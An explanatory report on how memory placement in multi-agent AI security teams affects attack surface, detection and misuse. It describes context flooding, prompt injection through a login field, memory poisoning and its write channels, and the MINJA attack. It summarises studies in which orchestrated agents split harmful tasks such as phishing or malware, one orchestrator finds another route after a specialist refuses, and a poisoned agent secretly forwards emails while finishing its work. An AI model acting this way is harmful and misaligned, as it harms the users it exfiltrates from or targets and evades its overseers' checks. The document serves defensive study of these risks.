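# Information Sharing and Memory Placement in Security-Critical Multi-Agent AI Systems

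## What agents remember, where it is kept, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned program, that uses software tools to take actions in steps towards a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents split a job between them and exchange results. Some of these systems do security-critical work, such as guarding a company's computer network, where a breach or an unnoticed attack can do serious harm. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, says the advice covers groups of agents that each have a language model, tools, permissions, data sources and a memory of their own.

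Designers of a multi-agent system must decide which records each agent keeps private, which records several agents can read, and which records the system summarizes over time. These choices determine how much an attacker gains by compromising one part of the system, and how much of an ongoing attack the agents and their human operators can reconstruct. Limiting the attacker's gain often conflicts with detecting the attack. If every agent can read everything, one compromised agent can leak all the records, and one false record can mislead all the agents. When agents can read only their own records, the agent holding the evidence that would expose an intruder may have no use for it.

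### The forms of memory

A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it stores text and includes some of it in later calls. *Agent memory*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), defines memory as any information or task state that outlasts a single model call and that an agent can receive again. Developers use the word for several quite different things.

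The context window is the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. A stored fact cannot influence the model's reasoning until a program copies it into the window. When a task outgrows the window, the software must cut older text or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey of how the design of agent systems creates security risks, describes an attack that exploits cutting, called "context flooding." The attacker keeps up a harmless conversation until the agent's safety instructions, which were at the beginning, have dropped out of the window, and then sends the malicious request.

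Message logs record what users, agents and tools have sent. OpenAI's Conversations API, one of AAIF's examples, stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs so that an application can continue a conversation in a later session or on another device. A log keeps an early statement alongside its later correction. If one message describes a server as clean and a later one describes it as infected, the model has to work out which is correct.

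An agent opens notes and files when it starts work or when it needs them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file of instructions written by people and also writes its own notes. AAIF warns against mixing the two, because something an agent inferred halfway through a task can then be treated as a rule that a person approved. Files are practical because anyone can open and correct them, but they also fill up with old decisions and half-finished guesses.

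A searchable store holds far more than the agent's context window. A program searches the store and copies the best matches into the window. Many stores search by similarity of meaning, which can return a passage related to the question but not the one the agent needed. Keyword search can work better for exact identifiers, such as file names and error codes. Exact matching matters a good deal in security work because an internet address with one wrong digit refers to a different machine.

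Saved task state records how far a job has progressed. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, keeps it in checkpoints so that a run can resume after a crash or a pause for human approval. It keeps facts that should carry over between runs in a separate store. Checkpoints and stored facts need different rules on access and deletion, because a pending approval is no longer needed once the run ends, while a fact about the network may be useful for months.

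This list leaves out some of what persists. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of lasting state in agents, includes things that few people would call memories: a saved password, a permission that a user has since withdrawn, a condition that will trigger an action next week. The survey applies six questions to every stored item: what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for which tasks, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it counts as evidence to weigh or as an order to carry out. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey's corpus dealt with the question of permission. The corpus is not exhaustive, but the gap suggests that researchers have put much more effort into making agents retain things than into controlling what those things can do.

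### Keep, share or abstract

A designer can keep any piece of information in local memory, which only one agent reads and writes, or in shared memory, which several agents read and at least one can write. The designer can also abstract it, replacing the detailed record with something shorter, such as a summary, a score or a general rule.

| Decision | Who can write | Who can read | How long an item lasts |
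|---|---|---|---|
| Keep locally | One agent | The same agent | Until that agent deletes it or loses its storage |
| Share | One or more agents, depending on the access rules | Several agents | Until someone with the right to delete it does so; copies that readers made can survive |
| Abstract | The agent or program that makes the summary | Anyone with access to the place where the summary goes | Often longer than the records behind it |

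Abstraction is an operation, not a third place to store memory, so it can be combined with local and shared storage. For example, an agent can keep raw logs locally and share a daily summary of them.

Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao of the University of California, San Diego, compared local and shared agent memory with the memory of multiprocessor computers in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They write that a shared pool makes reuse fast and easy, but without coordination the agents overwrite each other's data and work from stale or inconsistent versions. Local memory isolates the agents by default and scales better as agents are added, but their information diverges unless something synchronises it. Most real systems combine local working memory with selected shared items.

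Agent memory differs from hardware memory in that a processor writes a definite value to a definite address, while an agent may write a guess. Two agent entries can also contradict each other in meaning even though neither has overwritten the other. Yu and Zhao also note that there is no standard protocol for access to other agents' memory, including whether an agent may only read, only append, or read and write freely. Append-only access is attractive for security because it prevents an agent from erasing another agent's evidence, although the agent can still add false entries.

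Abstraction saves space and reading time but loses information. AAIF point out that a mistaken conclusion can remain in a summary after its source material has left the context window, which makes the mistake hard to catch. Ding and colleagues add that condensing can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action depends on, even when the summary does well on general tests of recall. Deleting an original record also does not delete the summaries, profiles and copies that other programs derived from it.

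### A team of four agents

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees assigns its network security to four agents. A network agent reads the logs of traffic between machines. A computer agent tracks which programs start and which files change on those machines. An account agent monitors logins and permissions. The fourth, an orchestrator, divides tasks among the others and collects the results.

The division of labour is conventional. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists monitoring networks, hardware and software, and personnel activity as separate tasks, then recommends correlating information from the different sources.

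A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a star, every message goes through the orchestrator, so a team of four, including the orchestrator, needs three links. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent directly, so four agents need 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 links, since each link serves two agents. For *n* agents, a star needs *n* − 1 links and a mesh needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a team of ten needs 9 links in a star and 45 in a mesh. A chain of four has three links, like the star, but a message from one end to the other passes through the two agents in between, and either can shorten or distort it.

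An attacker may be able to get a false statement into the team's memory without breaking into anything. One way is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, an outsider can type a sentence into the username box of the company's login page. The login fails, the system logs the attempt, and the account agent reads the sentence in the log. The sentence might tell the agent to record a certain internet address as belonging to an approved security test. If the agent stores that claim as a fact, the result is memory poisoning, and the false entry can mislead the team long after the failed login.

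When memory is local, only the account agent reads the false entry. The other three agents see it only if the account agent repeats it in a message. If all four agents read from the same store, the entry reaches all of them directly.

The shared store also gives the attacker more ways to reach an agent. If all four agents can write to it, the attacker needs to deceive only one of them, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of a deceived writer and an affected reader, compared with 4 for four local memories. If only the orchestrator can write to the store, the number falls back to 4 because there is only one writer to deceive. This restriction makes a false entry less likely but no less damaging, since four agents still read it.

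### Attack surface, reach and single points of failure

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The four-agent team's attack surface includes the login page, the emails and web pages that the agents read, and the console from which staff give them orders. The definition also applies to a single element of a system, such as the shared store. Every agent with permission to write to the store is a point of entry, even when the store has no connection to the internet.

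The "blast radius" of a compromise is the set of agents, data and actions that an attacker can affect after taking over one component. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that in a workflow developers have fixed in advance, a hijacked agent can use only the tools connected to it, although bad data still flows to the agents downstream. They consider the radius unbounded where agents communicate freely as peers, because a compromised agent can try to corrupt any other directly.

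Suppose the attacker controls the network agent. In a star with local memories, the attacker can change any firewall settings the agent can change and send false reports to the orchestrator. In a mesh, the attacker can also write to the computer and account agents. With write access to a shared store, the attacker can change what every agent reads, including agents that are idle at the time.

A single point of failure is a component that can bring down the whole system. Published definitions differ on whether the term covers only breakage. *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from the storage industry association SNIA, describes a component or path whose failure makes the system inoperable. *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, also includes a component that an attacker has compromised. The wider definition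 suits agents better because an orchestrator under an attacker's control keeps handing out tasks, perhaps leaving the infected server off the list, whereas staff notice when an orchestrator crashes and the team stops.

The supervisor's central position also helps with defense. Wibowo and Polyzos observe that every message in a supervised team passes through the supervisor, so a designer can put the checks in one place. A mesh has no single point that all messages pass through. The star's weakness and its advantage both come from having such a point, so a designer can't remove the weakness without giving up some of the advantage.

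Changes to the four-agent team show why the three terms need to be kept separate. If the company runs three synchronised copies of the shared store, losing one copy no longer stops work, so the store is no longer a single point of failure for breakage. However, synchronisation will spread a false entry to all three copies, so the entry's reach is unchanged, and the attack surface has grown by two machines. If the company instead removes the network agent's permission to write to the store, a compromise of that agent has less reach, although the agent still reads as much hostile traffic as before.

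### Three kinds of harm

Security standards divide harm to information according to what the information loses. NIST's *FIPS 199*, a US federal standard, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as disruption of access or use. In plainer words these are harms to secrecy, to correctness and to availability. (Correctness is a little wider than integrity in the standard's sense, since a careless summary can be wrong without any unauthorised person having touched it.)

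A placement that helps with one of them can hurt another. For example, the team's list of known weaknesses in the company's servers is worth stealing. Nelson and colleagues note that incident records can contain data on exploited vulnerabilities and recent breaches, and they recommend that only authorised personnel have access. If only the computer agent holds the list, an attacker can extract it only from that agent, but if the agent crashes in the middle of an attack, nobody has the list. Putting the list in the shared store solves that problem and lets the other agents check it against their own logs, but a successful prompt injection against any of the four agents can then disclose it.

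A summary is not always a good compromise. A thief can do less with "two serious weaknesses on the payment server" than with the full technical description, but the orchestrator has nothing to verify. If the computer agent has mixed up two servers, the error will go unchallenged.

The company could instead wipe every agent's memory at the end of each task. This removes planted entries and leaves little to steal, but it also destroys evidence. Nelson and colleagues recommend collecting and retaining incident data with its provenance intact, the record of where it came from and who changed it. They also report that organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two when NIST issued the previous version of the guidance in 2012. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an agent wiped after each task would lose what it learned earlier in the same incident.

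### Seeing every event and missing the attack

The harms described so far come mostly from agents having too much access. Situational awareness, a concept from research on pilots and control-room staff, helps describe the harm of too little. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats situational awareness as the basis of human decisions in changing conditions and identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on it. The model has three levels, each dependent on those below it. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* explains them with the example of an operator at a control panel. Perception is reading the instruments. Comprehension is combining the readings into a picture of what is happening. Projection is predicting how things will develop if nobody acts.

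Situational awareness here serves incident response, which means detecting, analysing and containing a security breach and recovering from it. Nelson and colleagues distinguish events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate security rules or the law. Of the six functions in their guidance, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and prevention, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Detection largely means deciding which events, alone or together, amount to an incident, and a divided team has trouble doing this.

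As a plausible example, suppose that on an ordinary day 1% of employees log in from an unfamiliar place, 1% have a computer that packs many files into an archive, and 1% upload several gigabytes to an outside storage service. With 1,000 employees, each of the three monitoring agents detects ten such events a day, nearly all of them harmless. If an agent raised an alarm every time, its alarms would soon be ignored, so each agent records its ten events in local memory without raising an alarm.

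An intruder with a stolen password now logs in as one employee, archives that employee's files and uploads them. The account agent records the login, the computer agent records the archiving, and the network agent records the upload. Together the agents have recorded every step, but no event stands out from the other nine of its kind.

If the three habits were independent, the chance of a given employee showing all three on a given day would be 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. Among 1,000 employees, this would happen innocently about once in 1,000 days. Real habits are not independent, since someone on a business trip may well do all three in an evening, so innocent matches will be more common than that. Still, unless the habits nearly always occur together, the combination is far stronger evidence than any one of them, and no agent in the team has all three in its memory. In Endsley's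 terms, the team has complete perception but lacks comprehension, so it has no basis for projecting the intruder's next step.

Adding an orchestrator doesn't automatically fix this. If the agents report only what they judge serious, the orchestrator receives nothing. If they send summaries without identifiers ("ten unusual logins, low severity"), it receives three counts but can't tell that one person is behind an item in each, so it misses the attack. The logs may also use different identifiers, with the network agent recording an internet address, the computer agent a machine, and the account agent a user. To connect the events, the orchestrator needs only the user, machine, time and kind of event, along with a table that links users and machines to addresses. Including the identifiers adds only a few words to a summary.

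Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring log data to a relatively small number of log servers and using software to connect related data from different sources. Because the volume is so high, they also recommend filtering the data down to an amount that people can analyse. This advice combines sharing with abstraction, but it also concentrates data on the log servers, which makes them the kind of store an attacker would most like to reach. They also warn that responders who don't search likely targets beyond the machine that raised the alarm may underestimate an incident, which can then continue on those targets indefinitely.

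Human defenders have failed in this way too. In early 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a federal agency by sending a team to break into its network without warning. The team stayed on the network for five months before telling the defenders, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. According to the assessment, decentralised teams and bureaucratic processes hindered the defence. Security Intelligence's *New cybersecurity advisory highlights defense in depth strategies* adds that in some cases the organisation had captured critical data but moved it to cold storage without analysing it properly. Without that analysis, even a united team might have missed the intruders for some time, so we can't tell from this case how much of the five months was due to the division between teams.

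## An experiment that compares private with shared memory

In the stolen-password example, each of the three monitoring agents recorded one step of an attack, and none had enough information to recognise it. Agents that carry out the steps themselves can miss their purpose in the same way. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents complete a harmful task for their own user, and whether this depends on how the team divides the work and what its members can read. The attacker in this study is the user, who types a harmful request in ordinary language and changes neither the models nor the software around them. In a company's security team, this would be a dishonest employee at the console or a thief using an employee's password.

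The tasks come from three existing test collections for single agents. BrowserART supplies 100 harmful web tasks, including phishing, fraud and defamation. OS-Harm supplies 44 desktop tasks, such as harassment and forging identity documents, which the agent attempts with mouse and keyboard. RedCode-Gen supplies 160 requests to write malware, 20 in each of eight categories. To see whether each team could still do ordinary work, the researchers also gave it 42 browser tasks, 50 desktop tasks and 50 programming tasks.

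The experiment compared 13 configurations. One is a single agent with all the tools. Six are stars, in which an orchestrator delegates to one executor (in three variants) or to two, three or four specialists. Two more arrange four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The other four add more memory to the four-specialist star and the mesh. The main results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and some of the tests were also run on five other models.

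Each run ends in one of four outcomes: the system refuses at the planning stage, an agent refuses after delegation, the agents take some harmful actions without finishing the task, or they complete the task. Recording the stage of a refusal lets researchers check which agent failed to object.

### A harmful task in single steps

Each of the four browser specialists performs one kind of action: clicking, filling in forms, scrolling or opening pages. In one task, the user asks for an email in which the sender poses as a vendor and mentions an invented meeting to get confidential project details from a company manager. A single GPT-4o agent refused. In the star, the orchestrator told the form-filling specialist to enter the address, then the subject, then the message, and told the clicking specialist to press "Send". No agent refused, and the email went out.

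Each time the orchestrator calls a specialist, the software starts it with a fresh context window that contains only its role description and the orchestrator's instruction. The specialist doesn't see the user's request, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other specialists' results unless the orchestrator includes them. An instruction to put an address in a particular field looks like routine office work. Hagag and colleagues argue that dividing the task leaves each specialist with too few signs of harm to refuse. They suggest that agents in a mesh, which has no orchestrator, refuse more often because each is responsible for the full task and can see the goal.

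The browser results for GPT-4o fit this account at first sight.

| Arrangement | Refused at planning | Refused after delegation | Some harmful actions | Harmful task completed | Ordinary tasks done, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 39 |
| Star, one executor with a detailed plan | 90 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 39 |
| Star, four specialists | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Chain, four specialists | 53 | 6 | 25 | 16 | 40 |
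| Mesh, four specialists | 78 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 34 |

Since there were 100 harmful tasks, the counts are also percentages. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, we can pool the outcomes from two arrangements, split them at random into two groups, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. For the single agent and the star, which completed 10 and 31 tasks, this happens less than once in 1,000 splits. The gap between the star and the mesh is even less likely to be due to chance. The gap between the mesh and the single agent, 7 against 10, would arise by chance more often than not. The results are therefore good evidence that this star is more dangerous than one agent, but not that the mesh is safer than one agent.

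An earlier paper, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025), similarly concluded that no single agent held enough context to identify the harmful objective. It also reported a rarer failure, in which a specialist refused and the orchestrator found another way to get the work done.

### The orchestrator could see the whole request

The specialists' narrow view explains why they didn't catch what the orchestrator let through, but it doesn't explain why the orchestrator refused less often. The orchestrator receives the user's full request, as the single agent does, yet refusals at planning fell from 75 to 45. Refusals after delegation hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop occurred at the orchestrator.

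Refusals dropped when the orchestrator had specialists to choose from, and the ability to delegate doesn't by itself explain the drop either. With only one executor, the orchestrator refused 94 requests when it handed over a rough plan, 90 when it handed over a detailed one and 82 when it gave one instruction at a time. Hagag and colleagues describe a responsibility gap, in which the orchestrator splits up the work without judging its safety and no other agent can judge the whole. Perhaps having to choose among specialists draws the model's attention away from the purpose of the request. This is a guess, because the study didn't vary the wording of the orchestrator's prompt separately. None of the prompts contained safety instructions, so refusal depended entirely on the models' training.

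Completed harm was lower with four specialists than with two in both the browser and the code tests, which is evidence against the idea that finer division hides harm better. In the browser, it was 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. In the code tests, it fell from 41 of 160 tasks to 38 and then 28 as the number of specialists rose. How the designer splits the tools seems to matter at least as much as the number of specialists.

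In the code tests, a single step can reveal the purpose of the whole task. An instruction to implement a function named after a type of network attack reveals much more than an instruction to fill in a form field. In the four-specialist star, agents refused after delegation in 51 of 160 runs, compared with 4 for the single agent. These late refusals did not make up for the drop in early refusals from 135 to 41, and the number of completed harmful tasks rose from 15 to 28. The chain completed the most, with 68. Its agents work in the order design, code, review and test, and Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request in the form of a finished design looks like a legitimate specification to the next agent.

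On the desktop, the single agent completed 2 of 44 harmful tasks, the star 4, the mesh 6 and the chain 7. Chance alone would often produce differences this large.

### Private memory, own reasoning and a shared history

To compare memory settings, the researchers kept the roles and the topology fixed and changed only what each agent could read. With private memory, an agent has its own internal state. The next setting adds a record of the agent's own earlier reasoning. With full shared memory, every agent can read the complete history of all agents' actions, observations and reasoning.

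This shared memory is narrower than a store that a security team keeps for months, because it holds only the history of the current task and the agents don't select what goes into it. The comparison therefore tests whether more context helps agents recognise a harmful task, but not whether they choose well what to record or what happens when an old entry turns out to be wrong.

| Environment and topology | Private | Own reasoning added | Full shared history |
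|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star (of 100) | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Browser, mesh (of 100) | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Code, star (of 160) | 28 (17.5%) | 34 (21.2%) | 38 (23.8%) |
| Code, mesh (of 160) | 33 (20.6%) | 31 (19.4%) | 24 (15.0%) |
| Desktop, star (of 44) | 4 (9.1%) | 6 (13.6%) | 4 (9.1%) |
| Desktop, mesh (of 44) | 6 (13.6%) | 7 (15.9%) | 8 (18.2%) |

The table counts harmful tasks that GPT-4o teams completed, so lower numbers are better. The browser star is the most informative case. If the specialists complied mainly because they couldn't see the rest of the work, giving them the full history should have made them refuse more often. Instead, the number of completed harmful tasks rose from 31 to 33, and refusals after delegation stayed at 2.

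One possible reason is that a history of actions may not state what the user wanted. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later testing framework by the same lead authors, has separate settings for whether agents can see the goal and whether they can see other agents' actions and reasoning. Another possible reason is that a specialist whose role is to fill in forms will do so whatever else it has read. The first explanation suggests passing the user's request along with each instruction, and the second suggests changing the specialist's role, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

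In the code tests, sharing was associated with more harm in the star and less in the mesh. Refusals after delegation fell from 51 to 40 in the star and rose from 43 to 51 in the mesh. Hagag and colleagues suggest that shared code helped the mesh agents check each other's work, and that in other settings the extra context helps a team carry out the harmful task. This is plausible, but an explanation that allows sharing to either increase or reduce harm could fit almost any result.

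### Which differences could be chance

The study describes one of the six rows in the table as a consistent improvement, two as a worsening (the code star and the desktop mesh) and three as no effect. Random dealing produces splits this uneven often enough to suggest more caution. A split at least as uneven as the code star's 28 to 38 turns up in about one deal in five, and one at least as uneven as the code mesh's 33 to 24 in about one in four. The desktop mesh rate rises steadily from 13.6% to 18.2%, but that is a difference of two tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 8 turns up in about three deals out of four.

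The strongest hint in the data is that the two code results point in opposite directions, with a rise of 10 tasks in the star and a fall of 9 in the mesh. If sharing had the same effect in both, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time, by a rough calculation. But the contrast could have appeared in any of three environments, which raises the chance of finding at least one this large to about 16%. The result is worth testing again but isn't yet a basis for design.

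These calculations treat the two sets of runs as independent, although both used the same tasks. Comparing outcomes task by task could detect smaller effects, but the published tables give only totals. With independent runs, a test would need about 650 runs per setting, compared with the 160 in the code tests, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 17.5% to 23.8%.

Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Language models judged the outcomes, and two researchers reviewed the cases flagged by an automatic check. The team later examined 10% of the remaining logs and corrected the discrepancies it found in 7% of that sample. If the unexamined logs had the same error rate, about 10 of the 160 code outcomes in each setting would be wrong. The difference between private and shared memory in the code star is also 10 tasks, although some of the errors may affect only the recorded stage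 of a refusal and not whether harm was completed.

### Ordinary work and resistance to misuse

A team that refuses every task is useless, so Hagag and colleagues report success on ordinary tasks as well as harmful ones. They emphasise that the star-shaped browser teams with specialists did better than the single agent on ordinary tasks but also completed up to 3.8 times as many harmful ones (38% against 10%).

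The 3.8 figure is solid, but ordinary work improved only from 39 of 42 tasks to 40 or 41, so it is safer to say that the specialists were no worse at it. That is still a warning for anyone who tests a team only on its normal duties, because such a test would not have revealed the extra harm.

With private memory, the browser mesh completed the least harm of the three four-specialist topologies, but also the fewest ordinary tasks, 34 of 42 (81.0%). With a full shared history it completed 41 (97.6%), while completed harm rose only from 7 to 8. This is the study's best case for sharing, and it makes sense because a mesh has no orchestrator to keep track of what the other agents have done. If the outcomes were divided at random between the two memory settings, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. But there were four informative comparisons of this kind (GPT-4o failed every ordinary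 desktop task in both the star and the mesh), so the chance of at least one such gap by luck is closer to one in nine.

Switching from private to shared memory seems to have helped one mesh with ordinary work but badly hurt the desktop mesh. With GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, the desktop mesh completed 14 of 50 ordinary tasks with private memory and 2 with the shared history. The star's total fell from 11 to 3. The mesh's drop is too large to be due to chance, and the full drop also appeared when agents could read only their own earlier reasoning. The extra text may have distracted the model or crowded out something it needed.

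### Differences between models

The rate at which agents completed harmful tasks depended more on the model than on whether memory was private or shared. In the browser star, Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, completed 35% of harmful tasks with private memory and 45% with the shared history. The rate rose from 37% to 41% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and fell from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues infer that sharing helps models with strong safety training recognise harm, but helps models with weaker safety training carry out harmful tasks.

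The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Chance would produce a gap like Llama's about one time in five, and GPT-5.4's fall amounts to two tasks. In the mesh, Llama's rate of completed harm was slightly lower with sharing, at 34% compared with 36%. All six models together completed 109 of 600 tasks in the browser star with private memory and 126 with the shared history, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. In the mesh, they completed 68 and 77. If sharing has a general effect on misuse in the browser, it is small compared with the gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama.

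Dividing the task had a clearer effect, at least on the weaker models. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful browser tasks as a single agent and 37% as a star of four specialists. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any browser arrangement. In the code tests, it completed no harmful tasks in any of the stars and only 2 of 160 in the chain. It did worst on the desktop, where it completed 5 of 44 harmful tasks as one agent and 7 with a single executor, again too small a difference to interpret.

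### What the study left out, and later tests

The study covers only a malicious user, not memory poisoning or a hostile agent inside the team. A shared history that looks harmless here could still be a serious weakness against either. The researchers also tested no monitors or other dedicated defences. Because the user states the whole task at the start, the study does not cover teams whose members hold different facts and have to pool them in discussion.

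In *ORBIT*, published in September 2026, Hagag and colleagues tested the division of the task again, running the browser tasks with a different model, Qwen3-235B. The combined rate of completed and attempted harm, which this study does not separate, rose from 17% with a single agent to 36% with agents arranged in a star. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 7 to 31 percentage points. This supports the earlier browser result, although it comes from largely the same team using the same tasks.

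*ORBIT* also adds the missing defences. A safety warning in the agents' prompts cut the star's rate from 36% to 7%. A monitor that judged each message and action separately, with no access to the history, cut it to 10%. The monitor's success counts against the view that single steps conceal the harm, because many individual messages must have looked suspicious to a model told to check them. The agents may therefore have failed partly because nobody had asked them to check. Hagag and colleagues caution that their attacks used fixed wording, which probably makes the defences look stronger than they would be against an attacker who adapts.

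*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first as single agents and then in pairs. In a pair, one agent receives the task and the other receives only the instruction that its partner passes on. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 15 of the 49 tasks alone and 38 in a pair. The count rose from 7 to 31 for Qwen3-Max, but fell from 10 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12 to 10 for Kimi-K2.5. Delegation therefore doesn't always make a system less safe, even when the agent doing the work sees only what its partner passes on.

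The comparison is imperfect because the delegating agent's prompt put it under pressure to finish, for instance with a deadline. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's score fell from 38 to 23. The score for pairs also counts any instruction that the second agent carried out in full, including ones that the delegating agent had rewritten to remove the harm. When GPT-5 was the delegating agent, it passed on openly harmful instructions in only 1 of 49 tasks, but its partner fully carried out 18. Ying and colleagues infer that the rewriting was often incomplete, but some of the 18 may have been harmless.

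*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of multi-agent web systems, reports a similar loss of context when the attacker is an outsider. In a test with a malicious website, stronger safety instructions reduced a single agent's exposure to the attack by 40% to 75%, because the agent avoided visiting the site. The study concludes that splitting the work among several agents fragments their awareness of context and leaves them less able to stop such an attack early.

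An orchestrator rewords a request when it turns it into instructions, and an experiment that tested rewording on its own gives the strongest reason to doubt that topology is a cause. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave single agents the same harmful tasks in blunt language and in the language of routine work. For example, a request to print a secret payment key became a request to check that the credential was in place. Across 114 tasks, the rewording raised compliance by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 24 for DeepSeek, but did not affect Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment did not divide tasks or restrict any agent's view, so some of the harm in earlier comparisons may come from the wording.

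The same experiment confirms that a refusal at planning matters. GPT-4o-mini, as the executor, complied in 6.3% of cases when a Claude planner refused and in 78.6% when the planner produced steps. The exact percentages depend heavily on which model judged the answers, as Liu and colleagues found when they had two other models rescore a sample. The attacker had also written the rewording in advance. Even with these limitations, the difference is very large.

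In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note more generally that changing an architecture often changes several things at once. The browser star and mesh differ in who coordinates, how many agents there are and which agents can see the goal. The gap between 31% and 7% reflects all of these differences together, so a designer who changes only the message links may not get the mesh's result.

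Some of these factors are easy to change. Liu and colleagues wrote in the executor's prompt that the planner had already validated and approved the task. When they told the executor to evaluate the task independently, compliance with the reworded requests fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. In the study by Hagag and colleagues, switching between private and shared memory never changed completed harm by more than 10 percentage points, though the tests differ and the numbers are not directly comparable.

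## False entries planted in agents' memory

In the experiments by Hagag and colleagues, the attacker was the team's own user, and the shared history lasted for one task. In memory poisoning, the attacker can be an outsider who never logs in, and the false entry can remain for weeks after the task that produced it.

### From outside text to later action

In the failed login example, the account agent stored a false claim that an internet address belonged to an approved security test. The claim does harm only if a later task brings it back into the context window and the agent acts on it, for example by ignoring an attack from that address.

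*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces each step to ordinary features of agent design. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one sequence of text, so it can mistake a line in a log for an instruction. When text from several sources shares the context window, the model can't reliably identify the source of each claim. Once the model decides to store an entry, usually no program checks it before it is saved. When the software later retrieves the entry, the agent treats it as existing knowledge.

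An entry can get into lasting memory through four "write channels":

- The agent obeys an explicit request to remember something.
- The agent follows a standing instruction from its developers to keep whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction carries the claim into a stored summary when the context window fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker supplied.

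An explicit request to remember something determines what the agent stores, but in the other channels the model decides what to keep, so the attacker must supply something that looks worth keeping. False procedures are especially harmful because the agent carries them out directly. Some agents also revise their procedures after each run and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so a false step can become more established with use.

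Commercial products have had flaws of this kind. In 2026 Cisco disclosed one, called MemoryTrap, in Claude Code's memory. It has since been fixed, but the fix closes only one route into one product. The more general question is how often the whole attack chain succeeds.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) tested how planted claims affected a later session in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer. In two scenarios, the stored claim led the agent to send hidden copies of emails or chat messages while doing its normal work. This happened in 9 to 15 of 15 trials, depending on the scenario and on whether a user or a schedule started the later task. Whenever the attack succeeded, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user had no failed task to investigate. With only 15 trials, the rates are imprecise. For example, 9 of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 80%.

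Many published success rates cover only one step of an attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied documents and web pages that cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which resurfaces in later conversations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model in that study stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of the cases where they had retrieved it. The 60% to 89% range excludes cases where the memory was never retrieved. The success rate for the whole attack, from storage to action, depended strongly on the model and the memory software.

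### MINJA and selective memory

An earlier attack, MINJA, showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the memory store. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker only sends the agent questions and reads its answers. The agent saves records of its past work and uses them as examples when answering new questions. The attacker's questions cause it to save records with faulty reasoning, which it then copies when someone asks about the attacker's chosen target. In a security blog post, *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, Schneider (2026) puts MINJA's success rate at planting records above 95%.

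That figure may not hold in real deployments. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) points out that MINJA needs separate text for each question it targets, so it doesn't extend easily to questions the attacker hasn't foreseen. The paper also argues that MINJA assumes the agent stores what users type nearly verbatim. Much current memory software extracts a few facts from a conversation, rewrites them and discards the rest, so a planted record may never reach the store or may lose the wording the attack depends on.

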